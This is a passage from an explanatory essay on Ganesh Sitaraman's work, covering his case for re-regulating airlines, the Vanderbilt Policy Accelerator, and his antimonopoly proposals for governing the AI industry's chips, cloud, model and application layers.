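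Some European law may be moving in the same direction. In *EU Big Tech Laws*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook that Sitaraman and Ricks are editing, De Streel (2026) considers whether the European Union's recent laws on large technology companies are a form of public utilities regulation.

### Airlines as a test case

Sitaraman applied this approach to the airlines in *Why Flying Is Miserable* (2023). According to an interview with the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, he traces the industry's small seats, confusing prices and repeated bailouts to "a single source: public policy". He gave a detailed version of the argument to a Senate antitrust subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2025).

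From 1938, the federal government decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. The agency in charge, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, gave each airline a mix of busy, profitable routes and quieter ones. It set fares to cover costs and a reasonable profit, assuming the airline filled a certain share of its seats. Airlines also had to treat customers fairly and could not use their power to take over other parts of aviation. The four largest airlines' share of passenger traffic fell from 81.9% in 1939 to 58.6% in 1972.

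The system ran into trouble around 1970. Airlines had bought large new jets just as passenger growth slowed, which left more seats empty, and then fuel prices rose. Because fares followed costs, the board had to consider raising them when the airlines most needed passengers. The board also stopped nearly all new routes. Economists argued that airlines would compete if the government let them, and critics on the left, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, said the industry had captured its regulator. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978.

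A Senate investigation had cited a prediction that the country could support as many as 200 efficient airlines. New airlines appeared, but most soon failed or merged, and by the end of the 1980s the nine largest had 92% of the market. Large airlines had organised their flights around hubs, where one connection gives a passenger access to dozens of cities, which small newcomers could not match. Alfred Kahn, the economist who had chaired the board and championed deregulation, admitted that the return of concentration had surprised him. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia publicly apologised for his vote, because airlines had left his state and fares there had soared.

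Defenders of deregulation reply that flying became much cheaper. Econlib (2013), an economics website, highlighted an article by the journalist Derek Thompson that found ticket prices had fallen by half in 30 years. The economist Clifford Winston adds that passengers put up with cramped seats because they prefer low fares, according to a rebuttal in ProMarket, a competition policy publication. Sitaraman answers that airlines' revenue per passenger mile, adjusted for inflation, fell about as fast before 1978 as after. Busy routes got much cheaper, but fares on quieter ones changed little or rose.

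This answer does not show that deregulation did nothing for fares. Costs were falling before 1978 partly because airlines were switching from propellers to jets, which they could only do once. At the time, airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines did for similar distances. The economists therefore seem to be right about average fares. Sitaraman has a better case on small cities and on the failed prediction that new airlines would keep the large ones in check.

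How concentrated the airline industry has become depends on the measure used. Sitaraman calculates that the four largest airlines had 51% of traffic in 1977 and 68% in 2024–25. ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025) counts how many airlines compete on each route, using figures from a consultancy that usually works for airlines. This is a sensible measure because passengers choose between the airlines on a route, but it is less useful for judging whether a new airline could survive.

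There is a similar dispute about hubs. The Reason Foundation's *Re-regulating airlines won’t help air travelers* says that Sitaraman exaggerates them. It cites the economists Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose, who found that, after adjusting for longer trips, a substantially smaller share of passengers changed planes in 2011 than in 1979. Sitaraman's figures instead measure how much of an airport's traffic one airline controls, such as Delta's 74% at Atlanta.

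He would regulate airlines without bringing back the old board. One of his ideas is a draft like those in professional sports, in which the four largest airlines would take turns picking small and mid-sized cities with little or no air service until every city had an airline. Each airline would have to provide a minimum number of flights, with fares capped according to distance. Some of these routes would lose money, so passengers on other routes would probably pay a little more.

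He also suggests that no airline should have more than about 30% of a large airport. This would let in competitors and make a storm in Atlanta less disruptive for the rest of the country. But he says hubs are valuable because one airline can offer so many connections from them, and a strict cap would remove some of that benefit.

### The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator

The casebook was the starting point for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for Political Economy and Regulation, a research centre that Vanderbilt announced on 28 February 2023 with Sitaraman as director and a budget of $6 million. The centre was part of Discovery Vanderbilt, a research programme to which the university had committed $80 million the previous October. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Announces Creation of The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator*, the first project was on networks, platforms and utilities,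 and Sitaraman and Ricks were already running it. The accelerator's stated aim is to take research, teaching and policy proposals quickly "from infancy to maturity". It publishes academic articles, as well as short policy papers and model laws that legislators' staff can use.

The accelerator's early work covered subjects close to those in the casebook. In September 2023 Ricks and Menand proposed regulating banks as public utilities, and in November the accelerator published its first papers on AI. In spring 2024 four law students produced a guide to public grocery stores for areas without a supermarket, with a model bill.

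The accelerator grew quickly in 2025. That May it announced new directors for AI and technology, for competition and regulation, and for public options, in addition to its existing director for industrial policy. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Our Approach* lists 17 people, including outside fellows. Sitaraman has recruited from both left and right, in line with his earlier hope for a cross-party alliance. The accelerator's advisers include Elizabeth Wilkins, who runs the progressive Roosevelt Institute, and Oren Cass, a former adviser to the Republican senator Mitt Romney, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Expands Leadership Team*. Joel Thayer, a later fellow, also works for the America First Policy Institute.

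The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has also taken up insurance, housing, shipping and the music industry. It found that state and local governments had spent over $420 million subsidising amphitheatres run by the concert company Live Nation, and that governments own half of these venues. It suggested that governments run the venues themselves or open the contracts to competitive bidding. In August 2026, Vanderbilt University reported, it proposed CityRx, a system of public pharmacies for New York City that would also support independent pharmacies. Both proposals directly apply the ideas in the 2019 book.

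The effect of this work on legislation is harder to determine. Vanderbilt Law School wrote in 2025 that members of Congress had introduced some of the accelerator's ideas as bipartisan bills, but did not name the bills. The accelerator's study of credit card interest caps is not an example of such influence, because it analysed proposals that politicians had already made.

Airlines are the most likely candidate. In January 2024 McGee and Sitaraman (2024) wrote *How to Fix Flying*, which the accelerator published jointly with the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group where William McGee works. About a week after the paper's launch in Washington, the group complained in *Congress Stalls on Airline Industry Reform in FAA Reauthorization* that lawmakers had left many of the reforms it wanted out of a major aviation bill.

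In May, Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Airport Gate Competition Act. It would push airports to keep at least 25% of their gates open to all airlines and to reserve no more than half for any one airline's exclusive use. The announcement by Warren's office lists the American Economic Liberties Project as a supporter but does not mention the accelerator, and Sitaraman later described the bill to the Senate as the two senators' proposal. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and expired with that Congress in January 2025. A witness from the low-cost airline Allegiant still spoke in favour of it at the hearing where Sitaraman testified that September, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Hearing Looks at Antitrust Issues in Airline Sector*.

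## The move to AI governance, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before Vanderbilt announced the accelerator, and AI soon became one of the centre's main subjects. Sitaraman had already written about it in 2019, when he, Ben Gansky and Michael Martin argued in a New York Times op-ed that AI was too important to leave to Google and Facebook alone.

On 10 October 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published two AI papers that Sitaraman had co-written, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, its dated list of work. One was an early version of an article with Tejas Narechania, a Berkeley law professor who had described machine learning as a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several. In the other, Sitaraman and Ramsay Eyre, a policy analyst at the accelerator, proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service and a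 broader US Technology Administration. The service would help the government meet its future technology needs without outsourcing, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*.

At the same time, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator released *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), a poll of 1,006 American adults surveyed in September. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that worked with the accelerator, reported that 68% would support breaking up the big AI companies "so that they don't control the entire sector". If the interviewers used those words, the question included an argument for saying yes. In a separate Vanderbilt poll in March 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). It would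 be odd if more Americans wanted to break up these companies than to regulate them at all, so the wording probably explains some of the difference. Still, both polls show support in both parties.

In late October Sitaraman and his team briefed staff at the White House, the FTC and Congress. He also spoke at a public event in Washington with Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. On 8 November he took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held with outside experts. The accelerator's executive director, Grace May, told Vanderbilt Law School that "these ideas are gaining traction", but the school did not name a bill or regulation that had resulted from them.

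### The AI technology stack

The Yale Law & Policy Review published the full article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a year later. In it, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) complained that people arguing about AI regulation had paid little attention to the industry's structure. They described the industry as a supply chain with four layers, the AI technology stack. For example, ChatGPT is an application that sends a user's question to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

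Chips are the most concentrated layer. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors ranged from 80% to 95%. TSMC had 58.5% of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, and only Samsung could make similarly small and powerful chips. Both depend on circuit-printing machines that cost up to $200 million each and come from a single Dutch company, ASML.

Cloud companies rent out computing power from warehouses full of these chips. Amazon had between 30% and 40% of this market, Microsoft had about 20% and Google was third. A newcomer needs enormous capital, and customers are reluctant to move because their software may work properly only on one company's system and some cloud companies charge them to take data out. Some businesses said even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch.

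The model layer includes training data, models and the ways of accessing them. Developers can download some models but can use others only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Because training is expensive, Narechania and Sitaraman expected only one or a few large models to survive for each type of use, such as writing text or making images.

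The market for applications looked competitive, with new ones appearing almost every day. But most application developers rented from companies further down the stack, some of which also competed with them.

### The harms and the case for rules in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman describe economic harms similar to those in Sitaraman's earlier essays on Amazon and Google. A company that controls something its rivals need can overcharge them, favour its own products, copy theirs or make it expensive to leave. Some of this had already happened. TSMC gave Apple priority during chip shortages, and Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that used its search data to train AI. Other examples were predictions. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge, for instance, that ASML had not obviously abused its position.

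They also worry about depending on so few suppliers. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips, and a mistake at one cloud company could shut down dozens of services. If hospitals all relied on one diagnostic model during a pandemic, a flaw in it would lead to the same wrong diagnosis everywhere. They then return to the subject of his 2017 book, arguing that profits from AI will go to a small number of executives and shareholders, who can turn them into political influence. The companies behind a few dominant models could also shape what people read and discuss.

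Antitrust law covers many of the economic harms, but they think it is too slow and too narrow to be enough. Enforcers have to wait until a company does something wrong, then sue companies one at a time in cases that often last years. The Supreme Court has also made several kinds of case hard to win. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to drive out a rival, for example, has to show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. In a 2009 case, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for access to its lines while selling its own service cheaply. The court ruled that AT&T had no duty to deal with them, so it did not have to offer them better terms. A cloud company could treat rival AI developers much as AT&T treated those providers.

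Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust law but add rules that apply before any harm occurs. They reject the advice to wait until the technology settles, because by then the companies will be rich enough to block regulation. They also think agencies understand technology better than judges do and can revise their rules more easily.

This argument compares agencies at their best with courts as they actually operate. Companies can challenge an agency's rules in court, and a new administration can repeal them. The article cites as a success the rules that required telephone and internet carriers to treat online services alike. But the Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules of this kind in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. A statute would be more secure. The authors deliberately leave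 open whether Congress, agencies or judges should introduce their proposals.

### Four tools

The first of the article's four tools is industrial policy, meaning public investment in domestic production. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductors. The article supports the spending but warns that subsidies can strengthen companies that already dominate. For example, the government wanted at least two new clusters of chip factories but did not require different companies to run them.

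The second tool is NPU law, the rules for infrastructure industries. A hypothetical cloud company shows how two of those rules would work. The company spends $2 to provide an hour of computing and charges customers $3. It also sells its own AI model. A rival developer rents an hour of computing to answer a batch of questions and has $1 of other costs, so it must charge at least $4 to break even. The same batch costs the cloud company only $3, so it can profitably charge $3.50 and take the rival's customers, even if the rival's model is just as good.

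Under structural separation, the cloud company would have to sell its model business. The new owner would pay $3 an hour like everyone else, and the cloud company would no longer gain by favouring it. But the cloud company could still raise its price to $5 or give a favourite customer a discount, so Narechania and Sitaraman say separation may need an equal-access rule as well.

An equal-access rule alone would let the company keep its model business but make it publish one price for computing for all customers, including itself. The model business would now have costs of $4 on paper. The company could still charge $3.50, because the 50 cents the model business loses is less than the dollar the cloud business makes from it. A regulator would have to check the price of the model as well as the price of computing, and make sure the company did not give its own engineers the newest chips first.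 The paper calls equal access second best because of difficulties like this, since it is much harder to see whether a company treats its model business fairly than whether it owns one.

Separation also has drawbacks. The 1906 law that kept railways out of other businesses covered any company in which a railway had a stake. A rule that strict would cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and young AI companies would have to find funding elsewhere. The paper is more cautious about separating chips from cloud computing, and suggests leaving them joined for now because engineers may get better results by designing the two together.

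They also propose interoperability rules. If every model accepted requests in the same format, a developer could replace OpenAI's model with Google's without rewriting much software. Another idea is federated learning, in which several companies improve a shared model while each keeps its own data.

The third tool is a public option, a government cloud that researchers and companies could use instead of Amazon's or Microsoft's. Japan was already building a public supercomputer for AI companies. The United States was planning a National AI Research Resource to give researchers computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman warned that this would help the dominant companies if it simply paid for researchers to use those companies' clouds. They write that a public option sets a price floor, but the effect they describe is closer to a ceiling, since customers can leave if private sellers charge too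 much.

Cooperatives, the fourth tool, belong to the people who use them, so they have little reason to overcharge. Universities, nonprofits and the government could own a research cloud together, or people could earn a share in a model by contributing data. The authors give no estimate of what either would cost. Raising money is a serious problem in an industry this expensive, and a cooperative cannot offer outside investors control or most of the profit.

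### Was the industry stable enough to regulate?

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI's industrial structure changes much more slowly than the technology, so legislators have no reason to wait. They have been right so far about chips and cloud computing. In a 2025 blog post, Sitaraman still named ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as the dominant chip companies. That September, a paper from the accelerator described a $600 billion cloud market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

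The model layer has been less predictable. According to the article, the first company in a market may gain an "insurmountable lead" because it learns from its users before competitors have any. OpenAI had that advantage in chatbots with ChatGPT, but it did not keep competitors out. By January 2026 the accelerator was listing Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI as companies whose models start-ups depend on.

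A market with three leading companies is still an oligopoly, and a rule for any company that competes with its own customers would continue to apply if the leading company changed. Rules that depend on the boundaries between layers are more likely to become outdated. The article describes cloud companies designing chips and Nvidia renting out computing power, and a structural separation rule would have to keep up with such changes.

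### The argument about open models

The best-known argument that the AI market is competitive appears in a leaked Google memo, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. In it, a Google researcher argued that volunteers working with open models were catching up quickly and at very little cost. The developer of an open model, or open-weight model, publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can download and run it. If good models are free, no company can charge much for its own.

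Narechania and Sitaraman think such hopes "go too far". Openness is a matter of degree, and Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models required companies with more than 700 million users to get its permission. An open model still needs chips and usually a rented cloud, so it does not reduce the power of Nvidia and Amazon. The cloud company can also promote its own model instead. A dominant company can use openness to extend its power, as Google did with Android, which is open source but shares the smartphone market with only one serious rival.

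In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, which gave the memo some support. Sitaraman acknowledged in his blog post that year that the model matched or beat its American rivals at a fraction of the cost. A free model of that quality limits what the leading companies can charge, so the article seems too pessimistic about competition between models.

Open models have done less to spread power. According to *Mind the Gaps*, a December 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the gap between publicly available models and the most advanced ones, which the leading labs keep to themselves, had widened during the year. This has little effect on prices, because customers cannot buy the private models, but it matters a great deal for the concentration of power that worries Sitaraman.

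### DeepSeek, Paris and public AI

Some commentators called DeepSeek's release a "Sputnik moment" for American AI. Soon afterwards, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance said that "excessive regulation" keeps out new companies. Many people concluded that the United States should leave its largest AI companies alone so that they could beat China.

In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman replied that this overlooks competition, which he considers one of the main sources of long-run innovation. Equal-access rules, for example, would help the small companies that Vance said he wanted to protect. He also called the model layer "more competitive" than chips or cloud computing, though he described even the newer companies as "well-resourced juggernauts". DeepSeek does not fit that description well. If a small company could catch up so cheaply, the cost of training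 was a weaker barrier than he and Narechania had thought, at least for a company willing to follow the leaders. DeepSeek did not make chips or cloud computing less concentrated.

Vance's objection still has some merit, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones. The 2024 article concedes in a footnote that a badly designed rule could create barriers of its own.

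Sitaraman's other work in this period was mostly about public AI, meaning computing power, models or services that government funds, owns or runs. In September 2024 he and Alex Pascal argued that public AI and utility-style regulation would strengthen national security. In May 2025 he and Karun Parek published *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a study of government programmes in nine countries that identified four common approaches. Such programmes show that public AI is politically possible, but its ability to restrain private companies depends on its size and price.

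The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's later AI papers are mostly by Sitaraman's colleagues. Asad Ramzanali, who directs its work on AI and technology, wrote the September 2025 paper on the cloud, which recommends structural separation and interoperability. In *AI Neutrality* (January 2026), he and Akhil Rajan proposed requiring companies like OpenAI to deal fairly with the start-ups that use their models. Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) is about what Congress should do if the investment boom ends in a wider economic crisis. He suggests turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud and passing a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. All three papers have a lot in common with the 2024 article, but Sitaraman did not write or co-write them.

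### What he has written about AI safety

At the end of the 2025 post, Sitaraman wrote that the debate over AI regulation in Europe and the United States had "largely been about safety", and that market structure would also determine the future of AI. He did not say that safety mattered less. In the 2024 article, he and Narechania said "emphatically" that they were not ranking AI's problems, and they mentioned the 2023 call for a pause in AI development without taking a side. Sitaraman did not dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe or endorse the warnings about it in either text.

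They do discuss how to stop people misusing AI. Because every user depends on a few cloud and model companies, the law could make those companies liable for what their customers do, or require users to have a licence. They acknowledge that this could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Such controls also work best when there are only a few companies to supervise, so regulators would find them harder to enforce if the article's other proposals succeeded and dozens of companies offered powerful models. An open model that anyone can run at home would be even harder to control.

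### Oligarchy abroad and a forthcoming book

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met with several technology executives in the French Alps. Sitaraman (2026) opens *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* with the seating arrangement, which Senator Chris Murphy called a "nightmare scene". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce sat on either side of President Macron.

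The essay appeared on 30 November in The American Prospect, where Sitaraman is a board member. He observes that foreign policy experts have spent a decade revising their views on globalisation, trade with China and military intervention, and argues that they have still not recognised concentrated wealth and power as a danger to national security. His 2017 book was about how the rich can take over a republic from within. Here he adds that oligarchy also corrupts a democracy's dealings with other countries. The seating plan illustrates the executives' status, but it does not show that they changed any government's decision. Governments also had an ordinary reason to invite the executives, whose companies build the technology the leaders wanted to discuss.

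Sitaraman is also writing a book on AI for Columbia Global Reports, the publisher of *Why Flying Is Miserable*. His biography in The American Prospect lists it as forthcoming, without a title or publication date.
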